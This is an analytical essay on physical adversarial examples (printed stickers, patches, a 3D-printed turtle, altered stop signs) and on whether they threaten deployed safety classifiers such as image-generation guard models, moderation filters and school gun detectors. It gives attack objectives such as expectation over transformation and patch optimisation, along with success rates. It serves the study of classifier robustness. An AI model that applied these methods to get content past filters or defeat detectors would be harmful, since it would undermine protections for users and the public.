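# What physical adversarial example research implies for deployed AI safety classifiers

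## Safety classifiers, adversarial examples and the argument that links them

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores an image, sound, text or whole scene for danger or policy violations, and triggers a block, alert or stop when the score is high enough. Companies use these models with image generators to block violent pictures, and schools connect them to security cameras to detect guns. Developers often test them on digital files, but in use much of the input is recorded from the physical world. A camera may film a corridor in bad light, a phone may pick up a voice from across a kitchen, or someone may photograph a printout. Capture means the whole path from a physical scene or sound to the data a model receives, including any printing or playback. A classifier that scores well on digital files may perform differently on captured input.

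For about a decade, researchers have made and studied physical adversarial examples, which are objects, printed patterns or sounds designed to mislead a model after a camera or microphone has recorded them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes an early case in which printed eyeglass frames let the wearer evade a face recognition system or pass for somebody else.

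Digital tests are an uncertain guide to how well physical attacks work. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes a test in which 144,000 adversarial examples aimed at models that read ballots were printed, scanned and scored. The attacks that did best on digital files were not the ones that did best on paper, so ranking threats by digital results alone would have put the wrong attacks at the top. Attacks whose printed patterns were closer to the digital originals were not more successful.

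### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A safety classifier usually works in two steps. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a conventional image classifier as a network that turns the picture into a list of features, followed by a small component that uses those features to label the picture safe or unsafe. Many newer classifiers are language models that take an image or audio as input and output a written verdict. If the model produces a score, someone must also choose the threshold at which the system acts.

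For each category of harm, OpenAI's moderation service for developers returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more confidence that the harm is present. In OpenAI's example, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. That makes sense for the war film, because a film archive would still want to show the frame even though the classifier is right about the violence.

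A classifier can go wrong in two directions. A miss is a dangerous case that it passes, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it flags. Moving the threshold trades one for the other. Take an invented filter and 1,000 test images, of which 100 are violent and 900 harmless:

| Threshold | Violent images missed | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 of 100 (2%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| 0.5 | 5 of 100 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
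| 0.8 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |

Which row is best depends on where the classifier is used. A children's service might accept the first row's 90 false alarms, but a newspaper's picture desk probably would not.

Researchers who want a single figure often report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. In the example it is 5%. More exactly, write M(τ) for the share of dangerous items that score below a threshold τ, and F(τ) for the share of harmless items that score at or above it. As τ rises, M can only rise or stay level and F can only fall or stay level. With a finite test set the two may never meet exactly, so *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) takes the threshold τ₀ at which the gap between them is smallest and averages the two:

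EER = ½ [M(τ₀) + F(τ₀)]

In that paper, genuine speech gets the higher scores; the formula above reverses the scale so that a high score means danger. Papers also use terms differently. In the survey *Audio Deepfake Detection* (2023), a "false alarm" is a fake recording that the detector accepts and a "miss" is a genuine one that it rejects, the reverse of the usage here.

The EER can stay the same even when photographing images makes a deployed filter much less accurate. Suppose somebody photographs all 1,000 test images off a screen, and this lowers every score by 0.3, with zero as the floor. An operator who had set the threshold at 0.5 now gets the results that 0.8 used to give, with 20 misses instead of five. The EER on the photographs is still 5%, because the calculation can lower the threshold to 0.2 and recover the old balance. The deployed filter's threshold stays at 0.5 unless somebody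 notices the problem and resets it. This example is simplified, since real capture will not shift every score by the same amount. Model upgrades can cause a similar problem. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that they may then need to recalibrate thresholds they have set themselves.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) gives both error rates for the safeguards on its video generator, which companies seldom have to publish. For self-harm, the safeguards missed 0.30% of unsafe output and wrongly blocked 5.40% of benign output. For extremism and hate, they missed 3.18% of unsafe output and wrongly blocked 0.89% of benign output. Different thresholds could produce that pattern, though the categories may also differ in how hard they are to judge. OpenAI also applied stricter thresholds to users it believed to be under 18, so what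 a filter lets through can depend on the user.

### Three kinds of classifier in use

Guard models screen what goes into or comes out of a general-purpose AI model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes one that checks every text and image a user supplies, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. If it finds a violation, it blocks the generation or the finished picture. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts written to produce forbidden images. An unsafe picture would still have reached the user for 1.09% of the prompts with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and 1.41% with GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, the two models tested. Because the prompts were deliberately difficult, these rates don't estimate how often ordinary users see such pictures.

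For speech, safeguards can do more than allow or block a reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), safeguards check both sides of a voice conversation as it unfolds. If they detect a possible danger, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources on the screen or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. Researchers are also building single guard models for many media. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) presents one for text, images, video and audio, and describes Meta's Llama Guard 4, an earlier classifier that screens text and images together. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained another guard model for many media, which returns a verdict, the categories violated and a written explanation.

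How developers test these guards bears on the opening question. Zhu and colleagues made one of their audio test sets by running written prompts through a speech synthesiser, so that audio never travelled through the air to a microphone. OpenAI evaluated its voice models on synthetic speech and on recordings from users who had agreed to share them, which is closer to real use. But the two sets differ in what people say as well as in how it was recorded, and the scores are for the voice model's replies, so comparing them can't isolate a microphone's effect on a safety classifier. The public record has a different gap for still images, because the category-by-category performance figures in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) cover only text, although the model also accepts images.

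Detectors on security cameras work only from images captured through a lens, so they have no digital original to use instead. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches existing camera feeds for objects resembling guns. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, alerts above a set threshold go to the company's monitoring staff, then to school security, and school officials decide whether to involve the police. Omnilert advertises in *Real-Time Human Verification* that once somebody has confirmed a threat, a tap or click can call police, lock doors and sound alarms. A competitor, ZeroEyes, also advertises that its staff review every detection before an alert goes out, in as little as three to five seconds.

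Monitors, in the sense used here, watch a running machine such as a car or a robot. A monitor may check whether a person is standing in the machine's path, or whether the camera image is still good enough to rely on. Depending on the design, it can warn an operator, slow the machine or stop it. A false alarm from a monitor can do more harm than one from a guard model, which only deprives the user of a harmless picture. Stopping a car on a fast road for no reason is dangerous, so lowering the alarm threshold does not necessarily make the machine safer.

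### Deliberate attack and ordinary degradation

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, add that the input should still resemble a valid one to a human. This condition fits pixel changes too faint to see, but it fits physical attacks only loosely. A brightly printed pattern on a shirt is visible to everyone, and passers-by only have to take it for a shirt. Attacks can make a classifier miss harmful inputs or flag safe ones, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) covers the second kind of error in guard models.

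The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) divides attacks on machine vision by where they happen. Digital attacks change pixel values, so the attacker needs access to the data. Physical attacks change what is in front of the camera, such as a road sign or the light that falls on it. They require no access to the computer, but the attacker cannot control how the lens, the sensor and the software behind them alter the pattern.

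Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model's internals to work out which changes to the input will move the output most. A black-box attacker lacks this access but can sometimes send the model inputs and see its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions but defend them as a worst-case test. Even a black-box attack may be difficult against a security camera, because the scores go to a control room and a person on the pavement can't see them. That leaves the attacker to rely on transfer, the success of an adversarial example against a model other than the one used to make it. The attacker builds or borrows a substitute model, uses full access to it to make the example, and hopes the example also works on the target.

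Adversarial examples are different from ordinary, unintentional degradation, such as lens blur, microphone echo and the compression websites apply to uploads. *SlopeGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, includes a typical test of ordinary degradation. It applies blur, cropping, compression and random noise to a test set, each with a probability of one half. When all four are combined, only about one image in sixteen is left unchanged. When they are applied one at a time, about half the images are unchanged, and because the reported results cover the full set, they understate any loss on the degraded half. A test like this shows how well a detector handles accidental degradation, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the harm an attacker could do by searching for the worst change.

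Audio can also degrade without an attacker. In 2024 OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reported anecdotal evidence that poor audio quality, background noise and echoes made that model's safety behaviour less robust. OpenAI has since replaced the model.

Whether an altered image counts as an attack or as ordinary degradation depends on intention and method, so the same operation can be either. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, much as a careless user might, without optimising anything. Blur that a fraudster adds to get past a filter is an attack, even if the pixels are identical to those of a degraded image in a benchmark.

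### The inference in five premises

People who cite physical adversarial examples as a warning about deployed classifiers are making an inference with several steps, and they rarely spell them out. In full it runs like this:

1. An adversarial effect can survive capture.
2. The effect lasts across the conditions met in use, such as changes of distance, angle and lighting.
3. The attack works without access to the model's internals.
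4. The model's error changes what the whole system does.
5. Deployed safety classifiers resemble the models that researchers have tested.

If all five premises are true, somebody with a printed object or a loudspeaker can make a deployed safety classifier miss a danger or raise a false alarm, even if the classifier scores well on digital files. Each premise could be false independently of the others, and the conclusion would change depending on which one was false.

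If adversarial effects did not survive capture by a camera or microphone, those devices would act as a defence, and the only threat would come from people who can give a model a file directly. That would help gun detectors but do little for guard models, which routinely accept uploads.

If adversarial effects persisted only from one distance and in one light, an attack would work only where the attacker controls the view. That would include a person holding a document up to their own phone, but not a person walking past a camera on a school roof. *AdvScene* (2026) lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing artefacts and sensor noise as the variations a physical attack has to withstand. A standard method for preparing for them, expectation over transformation, optimises one example for its average effect over many such changes.

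If attacks required access to a model's internals, keeping a classifier private would be a strong defence. Guard models whose weights anyone can download would still be exposed, as would every product that uses one unchanged.

The fourth premise concerns the gap between model-level success, a wrong output on a frame or clip, and system-level success, a wrong action by the complete product. Wang and colleagues, in work that helped to motivate *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), found that attacks which made a detector fail more than 70% of the time could still leave a full driving system's behaviour unchanged after the detector's output had passed through tracking, planning and control. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) similarly argues for studying the surveillance pipeline rather than the isolated model. If later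 stages generally stopped model errors from changing what the system does, model-level success rates would overstate the danger, perhaps by a lot. Human review stops only some errors, because staff who check every alert can dismiss a false alarm but receive no alert about a gun that the detector missed.

If safety classifiers did not resemble the models in the experiments, the research would be a source of hypotheses about them but not evidence. It is also possible that only some safety classifiers resemble those models. A gun detector is an object detector, a type of model that researchers have attacked with printed patterns for years, while a guard model that reasons in writing about a picture is less similar to the networks that misread road signs.

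The argument from ordinary degradation is much shorter because it involves no attacker. It doesn't depend on access to the model or on how well a planted pattern survives. It requires only that capture pushes some scores across the threshold and that the system acts on the result. Even if the first three premises all failed, operators would still have to find out how the classifier performs on their own cameras and microphones.

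## Why some adversarial examples survive a camera

Cameras destroy some adversarial examples and preserve others. Early adversarial examples were digital pictures in which an algorithm had changed many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. A printer, a lens and a phone's software can disrupt such small changes. If they always did, premise 1 would be false for images. Coarse patterns tend to survive better than fine ones, and an attacker can greatly improve a pattern's chances by preparing it for the camera.

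### What happens to a small pixel change

Suppose every pixel in a plain grey area of a digital picture has the value 100, on a scale from 0 to 255. Somebody adds a faint chequerboard, so that neighbouring pixels alternate between 104 and 96. (Real adversarial patterns are irregular, but a regular one is easier to follow.) A person still sees plain grey, but a model reading the file receives different numbers.

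Somebody has to print the pattern or show it on a screen before a camera can record it. Neither method reproduces colours exactly, and ink spreads on paper, so the lighter and darker squares might come out with brightness values of 102 and 98. The light in the room then brightens or darkens the whole pattern. Halving the light halves both values and the gap between them, but the lighter squares are still about 4% brighter than the darker ones, and a camera that lengthens its exposure will restore most of the gap. Shadows and glare can do more harm because they fall on only part of the pattern.

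Distance can remove the pattern. When the camera is far enough away, each pixel covers equal areas of light and dark squares and records their average, which is 100. No later step can recover the chequerboard. If the squares were ten times as wide, the camera could resolve them from the same spot. Turning the page away from the camera has a similar effect in one direction, because it shrinks the pattern's width in the image but not its height.

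The lens blurs the scene slightly, which weakens fine detail more than coarse detail. The sensor then adds noise. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) lists three sources: the physics of light detection, heat in the pixels and the circuit that reads them out. Random noise of a few levels can hide a difference of four levels. Most sensors also measure only one colour at each pixel. As *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) explains, the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, so two-thirds of the colour values in a photograph are estimates. A pattern that depends on one pixel being redder than the next may therefore not be recorded.

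Software then turns the sensor's readings into a photograph, usually on a dedicated chip called the image signal processor. It corrects for the colour of the light, adjusts contrast and reduces the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels to as few as 256, which can merge two nearly equal values. Noise reduction smooths away fine variation from the sensor or a printed pattern, and sharpening boosts whatever fine detail is left. Many phones also merge a burst of frames into one picture. This averages out random noise, but a printed pattern should survive because it appears in every frame. According to *Mobile Computational Photography*, two manufacturers can tune the same chip differently, so the effect on a pattern varies from phone to phone.

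Next, the camera compresses the picture. JPEG, the most common format, saves space by storing fine detail less precisely. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) adds that this stage may include chroma subsampling, which stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Finally, the classifier's software shrinks the picture to the model's input size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, which blends neighbouring pixels again.

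Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, found that a camera's image processor can introduce or amplify adversarial patterns as well as weaken them. They placed one classifier design behind four image processors, two of them commercial chips, and optimised adversarial changes for one processor at a time. With the targeted processor, the classifier gave the intended wrong label for 93.5% to 98.2% of pictures. When they moved the changes from one commercial chip to the other, the classifier gave a wrong label of any kind for only 28.4% or 34.3%, depending on the direction.

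In that experiment, Phan and colleagues added the changes directly to the sensor's raw data, so it tests only the processor, not the effects of printing, lighting or the lens. They also showed altered pictures on a monitor and photographed them through two different lenses. Attacks designed to work through one lens but not the other succeeded about 90% of the time with the intended lens and less than 10% with the other. Two cameras running the same safety classifier can therefore differ in how easy they are to fool. A school district that owns several makes of camera can't assume that a test result from one applies to the others.

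### Printed pictures and a phone

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether small adversarial changes would still work through a camera, which was not known at the time. They altered pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to mislead Inception v3, an image classifier whose internals they could inspect. They printed the original and altered versions on office paper and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone, in ordinary indoor light and with the camera pointing roughly straight at the page.

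Codes in the corners of each sheet let software straighten the photograph and crop every picture back to its original size. This removed most of the effect of distance and angle before classification, so the experiment was a weak test of those two factors, though a fair one of printing, lighting and in-camera processing.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced a measure, the destruction rate, for how many adversarial examples lose their effect:

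d = R / N

N is the number of pictures that the classifier labels correctly before the digital alteration and wrongly after it. R is the number of those pictures that it labels correctly again after someone prints and photographs the altered version. The rate, R/N, is 0% if every attack survived and 100% if none did.

They compared three ways of computing the alteration. The "fast" method makes a single step, while the "basic iterative" and "least-likely class" methods refine the picture in many small steps. The last of these aims for whichever label the classifier considers least probable. These are the results for the largest alterations they photographed, which they say a person would perceive as slight noise if at all:

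| Method | Altered files labelled correctly | Photographs of them labelled correctly | Destruction rate, random pictures | Destruction rate, preselected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The least-likely class method was by far the strongest on digital files but the weakest once its pictures were printed and photographed. The classifier correctly labelled 60.0% of the photographs of pictures altered by this method, not far below the 71.1% it managed on photographs of the unaltered originals. The fast method was almost as effective in print as on digital files. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods find subtler changes, which printing and photography destroy more easily. A decade later, the ballot experiment described earlier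 found a similar mismatch between digital and printed results.

The last column covers pictures that an attacker would probably have chosen, where the classifier had already given the altered file a wrong label with a probability of at least 80%. Choosing pictures this way helped the fast method but hurt the other two. Apparently, high confidence on the digital file sometimes indicated that the pattern depended on exact pixel values.

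The size of the alteration also mattered. The fast method's destruction rate on random pictures rose from 12.5% to 61.1% with the smallest alterations tested. The samples were small, with 102 pictures at the start of each condition. A picture counted only if the classifier got the original right and the altered file wrong, so the 12.5% seems to rest on about 50 pictures.

To separate the effects of camera capture, the researchers also applied one transformation at a time to 1,000 digital pictures. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, as many as 80% to 90% of the examples from iterative methods, but no single transformation destroyed every example. This difference matches how the chequerboard behaves, since it keeps its relative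 contrast in dim light but disappears when neighbouring squares blend.

Kurakin and colleagues did not try to adapt their patterns to the camera, so they regard their success rates as a lower bound on what a more careful attacker could achieve. Photographing the pictures also lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered ones, from 85.3% on the files to 79.8% on the photographs in the set used for the fast method.

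### The objection from a moving car

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that earlier experiments had ignored the movement of a car's camera. They claimed that an altered stop sign misleads a detector only from a small range of distances. An approaching car sees the sign from many distances, so they expected it to read most frames correctly and a simple majority vote over recent frames to give the right answer.

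Researchers altered photographs of stop signs by three methods to fool YOLO, a widely used object detector, then printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. At half a metre, the destruction rates (the share of altered images that no longer fooled the detector once photographed) were 78%, 32% and 51% for the three methods. At a metre and a half, they were 82%, 86% and 93%. The researchers also fixed printed signs over a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misclassified the signs. On one drive, it classified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others.

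The evidence from the longer distance is thinner than the percentages suggest. At a metre and a half, the detector found only 28% of the unaltered prints, so it performed poorly even without an attack. The three destruction rates at that distance match counts out of 28, which suggests that they cover only the 28 signs whose unaltered prints the detector found. Greater distance also did not always destroy more of the adversarial examples. Against a separate road-sign classifier, the fast method's destruction rate fell from 70% to 22% as the camera moved back, though by the same arithmetic the 22% rests on nine signs. Lu and colleagues thought the patterns made for this classifier were coarser and so easier to pick up from further away.

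They also conceded that their attack on the detector might be weak, since much of it targeted outputs unrelated to recognising a stop sign. Their conclusion is milder than the paper's title. They wrote that existing methods worked only in carefully chosen situations, and left open whether anyone could make an example that worked in most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact".

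### Preparing one pattern for many views

OpenAI responded within about a week. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Inception v3 labelled an altered picture of a cat as a desktop computer, but labelled it as a cat again when the picture was enlarged by only 0.2%. The two sides disagreed over whether an attacker who planned for such changes could do better.

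Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, compared three attacks meant to fool an image classifier at any magnification from one to five times. The first was optimised for a single magnification and worked only there. The second was optimised for magnifications of one, two, three, four and five times, and it worked at those five but failed in between. The third, expectation over transformation (EOT), sampled magnifications at random from the whole range during optimisation, and it worked across that range.

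An expanded version of the paper under the same title, by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), states the objective as follows:

Choose x′ to maximise E_{t∼T} [ log P(y_t | t(x′)) ]

subject to E_{t∼T} [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The symbols mean:

- x is the original image, or the colouring of an object's surface, and x′ is the altered version.
- t is one change that may happen between what the attacker makes and what the model receives, such as a rotation in dimmer light. t(x′) is the altered image after that change.
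- T is the distribution of changes the attacker has chosen to prepare for, and t∼T means that t is a random draw from it.
- y_t is the wrong label the attacker wants. Its subscript stands for "target" and has nothing to do with the change t.
- P(y_t | t(x′)) is the probability the model gives to that label. The logarithm, log, rises and falls with it.
- E is the average over random draws from T.
- d(t(x′), t(x)) measures how different the altered and original versions look after the same change, and ε is the limit on the average difference.
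- [0, 1]ᵈ means that every pixel value must lie between 0 and 1. The raised d is the number of pixel values and is unrelated to the distance d.

The attacker looks for one altered image that has a high average probability of getting the wrong label across the chosen changes, without looking too different from the original. The computer estimates that average from random samples and adjusts the image step by step, which requires white-box access. To keep the computation manageable, Athalye and colleagues replaced the fixed limit ε with a penalty that grows with the visible difference.

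"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" first reports tests in simulation. For each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the researchers chose a wrong label at random, altered the picture to produce that label, and tested it under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, shifting, lighting and noise. The classifier gave the intended label in 96.4% of tests on average. The researchers then altered the surfaces of 10 3D computer models of objects, with 20 intended labels each, and tested each altered model in 100 random poses. The average success rate was 83.4%, but it varied much more between objects and labels, and some combinations did far worse than the average.

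For the physical test they 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball in colour. The printer's colours were noticeably wrong, so they had included colour errors in T, along with lighting and camera noise. The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. They photographed each altered object 100 times:

| Altered object | Intended label | Intended label given | Another wrong label given | Labelled correctly |
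|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The baseball failed to get its intended label in 41 of 100 photographs, so labsix overstated the baseball's reliability in its post *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), which said the objects reliably fooled neural networks "no matter how the objects are looked at".

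Which column matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who only needs the object to go unrecognised would have succeeded in 98% of the turtle photographs and 90% of the baseball photographs. One trying to set off a gun alarm with the turtle might do better than 82%, since the most common label after "rifle" was "revolver", which a gun detector would presumably also flag. The photographers walked around the objects and moved them up and down, but did not draw viewpoints at random from a defined range, so the percentages may not hold for a particular room or route.

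In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that fooling a classifier was not the same as fooling a detector. A classifier labels the picture it receives, but a detector must first find the object and draw a box around it, and the box is seldom in exactly the right place. A pattern would therefore have to survive shifts of the box as well as changes in size, angle and lighting, and they knew of no evidence that anyone had made such a pattern.

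Two months later, three of the same four researchers made an adversarial example that survived a camera, described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They took frames from videos of a camera approaching stop signs and searched for a single pattern that lowered the detector's average score across all the frames. Patterns that worked across many views needed large, obvious changes to the sign, and the printed versions needed larger changes than the digital ones.

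The researchers also tested resizing by halving a picture's resolution and enlarging it again. A small change prepared for a single picture then stopped working, and the detector went from finding none of 10 signs to finding all 10. A pattern prepared for many views still hid the sign in 102 of 110 frames after resizing, down from 109.

### What an average can hide

EOT optimises an average, and researchers usually report one too. Take an invented attack that somebody photographs 100 times from three distances:

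| Distance | Photographs | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 metres | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| 10 metres | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| All | 100 | 87 | 87% |

The attack never works from 2 metres, but its overall success rate is 87% because only one photograph in ten was taken from that distance. Giving the three distances equal weight would lower the rate to 64%.

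When somebody carries a hidden gun towards a camera, the attack's lowest success rate along the route is what matters, because a single correct detection can be enough to raise an alert. This attacker would fail at 2 metres. Somebody who holds a picture up to their own phone can choose the distance and would succeed 98% of the time. An operator who wants to know the worst an attacker could do therefore needs the results for each condition.

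The logarithm in the EOT objective helps prevent an adversarial example from failing completely at one distance. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.1, while that of 0.01 is about −4.6, so a view in which the intended label is very unlikely pulls the average down sharply. But if that view makes up only a tenth of T, its contribution shrinks to about −0.46, and gains in other views can outweigh it. If the view is not in T, it has no influence on the result.

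One of the printed stop signs in the December experiment shows the problem in real data. This was the brighter version of the most heavily altered sign, and these are the frames in which the detector Faster R-CNN found it:

| Background and distance | Altered sign detected | Ordinary sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, far | 0 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Trees, medium | 1 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Trees, near | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
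| Sky, far | 0 of 28 | 0 of 24 |
| Sky, medium | 0 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Sky, near | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

In total, the detector missed the altered sign in 77 of 100 frames. The attack clearly worked when the sign was in front of trees, but it almost always failed when the sign was close and against the sky. The 28 misses from far away against the sky are hardly evidence that the attack worked, because the detector also missed the ordinary sign there every time. The comparison is less exact because the ordinary sign was 20 inches across and the altered one was 30. Lu and colleagues concluded that it is hard to make a detector miss a nearby stop sign, which is the one a car most needs to detect.

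*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports a similar pattern with other attacks. Five published methods succeeded about 45% of the time on average against the detectors alone, but none made the test vehicle run a stop sign at common speeds. Their success was low at the distances where the car had to decide whether to brake. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector recognized the sign in 90.4% of frames under one of the attacks.

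The turtle establishes premise 1 for images. An attacker who can inspect the model can prepare for the camera, so a camera alone is not a defence. Later researchers used EOT to make adversarial patches and to break defences that randomly transform the input. None of this establishes premise 2 for a given deployment. Athalye and colleagues say that their method gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution, and the distribution they used for the turtle covered every rotation but only a narrow range of camera distances.

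An attacker can choose a wider distribution of conditions, but the pattern then generally needs a larger change, which makes it easier for a person to notice. If the distribution is wide enough, no pattern works. For example, if every pixel could take any value at random, nothing the attacker printed would affect the model's input. An operator therefore can't predict from the objective alone how a particular pattern would perform in a particular corridor. Somebody has to photograph it there, at the distances and in the lighting expected in use, and record its operational envelope, the range of conditions in which it works.

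## Adversarial patches and altered stop signs

Cameras can blur faint changes, so an attacker may instead use an adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one part of a scene. The patch can use any colour a printer can produce, so its contrast is often strong enough to survive a lens and compression. A patch can also work in many scenes, whereas a faint change spread over a whole image usually works only on that image. This means one person can design a patch and others can print it.

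### One sticker for many scenes

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a sticker intended to get an image classifier to label any photograph containing it as a toaster. They used a variant of expectation over transformation (EOT) in which the average also covers backgrounds and positions:

Choose p to maximise E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log P(y_t | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here p is the patch, x is a photograph from a training set X, and l is a position drawn from L. A(p, x, l, t) is the photograph after a computer applies a change t, such as a rotation, to the patch and pastes it in at l. As before, y_t is the label the attacker wants. The formula does not limit how conspicuous the patch may be.

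Brown and colleagues think the attack works because these classifiers must give a single label to a picture that may show several things. The classifiers learn to label the most prominent item, and the patch is more prominent to them than any real object. An object detector labels each object separately, so the researchers expected it to report a toaster where the patch was without changing its other labels. If they are right, a gun detector would still find a gun lying next to the patch. A content filter that gives a whole picture one label could be more vulnerable.

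"Adversarial Patch" tested patches of various sizes on five classifiers, pasting them digitally into 400 random photographs for each measurement. One test used four classifiers to make the patch and the fifth to test it. The patches worked far better than a picture of a real toaster, but they had to be much larger than the changes needed to fool a known classifier on a single image.

There is less evidence from physical tests. When the researchers put a printed sticker on a table beside a banana, the classifier VGG16 went from 97% confidence in "banana" to 99% in "toaster". They had used VGG16, among other classifiers, to make the patch, and they give no success rate for printed stickers. The sticker also had some effect on a phone app they had not used to make it, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They thought this weaker result might be because they had not adjusted the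 sticker's colours for printing.

People can see a patch, so an attacker has to consider who will look at it and how they will interpret it. Brown and colleagues note that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that people who do notice a patch may take it for art. Patches are harder to disguise on traffic signs, whose plain, uniform designs make changes stand out, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022). In *ShapeShifter* (2018), which describes an attack on stop-sign detection, the researchers expected people to notice the changes but still recognise a stop sign. Someone trying to get a picture past a content filter may not care whether people notice the patch.

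An attacker who can visibly alter a stop sign has easier options than an adversarial sticker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down takes less expertise than designing a sticker, and that self-driving cars must cope with missing signs anyway. Similarly, someone who wants to get a gun past a camera can carry it in a bag. A patch adds to the danger only where simpler methods would fail or attract more attention than the patch.

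### Stop signs labelled as speed limits

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered full-size road signs. They trained two sign classifiers and had full access to both. One covered 17 types of US sign and was 91% accurate on its test set. The other covered German signs, with US stop signs replacing the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate.

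They confined the pattern to the sign, because an attacker can put stickers on a sign but can't control the trees behind it. They also penalised colours that a printer would reproduce badly. So that the pattern would work from different views, they used real photographs of signs from various distances and angles as well as simulated changes.

In a follow-up, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues added a penalty for roughness, measured by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 104, 96, 104 and 96 scores 24, while 104, 104, 96 and 96 scores 8. The penalty therefore favours broader areas of colour, which a camera can resolve from further away, and the researchers found that it increased the attack's range. Such constraints help an attacker make a patch, but *AdvScene* points out that they don't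 settle how to evaluate one.

For the stationary tests in the 2017 paper, the researchers photographed the signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees to the side:

| Altered sign | Classifier | Intended wrong label | Positions where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign under a printed poster | US | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 |
| Stop sign with stickers resembling graffiti | US | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 |
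| Stop sign with stickers resembling abstract art | US | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 |
| Stop sign with stickers resembling abstract art | German | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 |
| Right-turn sign with an altered arrow | US | Stop | 11 of 15 |

The graffiti stickers worked from all seven positions at 15 feet or more, but from only one of the five positions at 5 feet. The right-turn sign is the closest of these examples to a false alarm, since a car that acted on the "stop" label would stop for no reason. The classifier gave "stop" a probability of at most 52% for that sign, and once only 13%, so a system that required high confidence before acting would not have stopped.

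For the drive-by tests, the researchers fixed a phone to a car and drove towards the stop sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 miles per hour, then classified every tenth frame of the video. The poster produced the intended label in every sampled frame. The abstract stickers did so in 84.8% of sampled frames with the US classifier and 87.5% with the German one. The paper doesn't give the number of frames, and these percentages could come from as few as 33 frames for the US classifier and eight for the German one.

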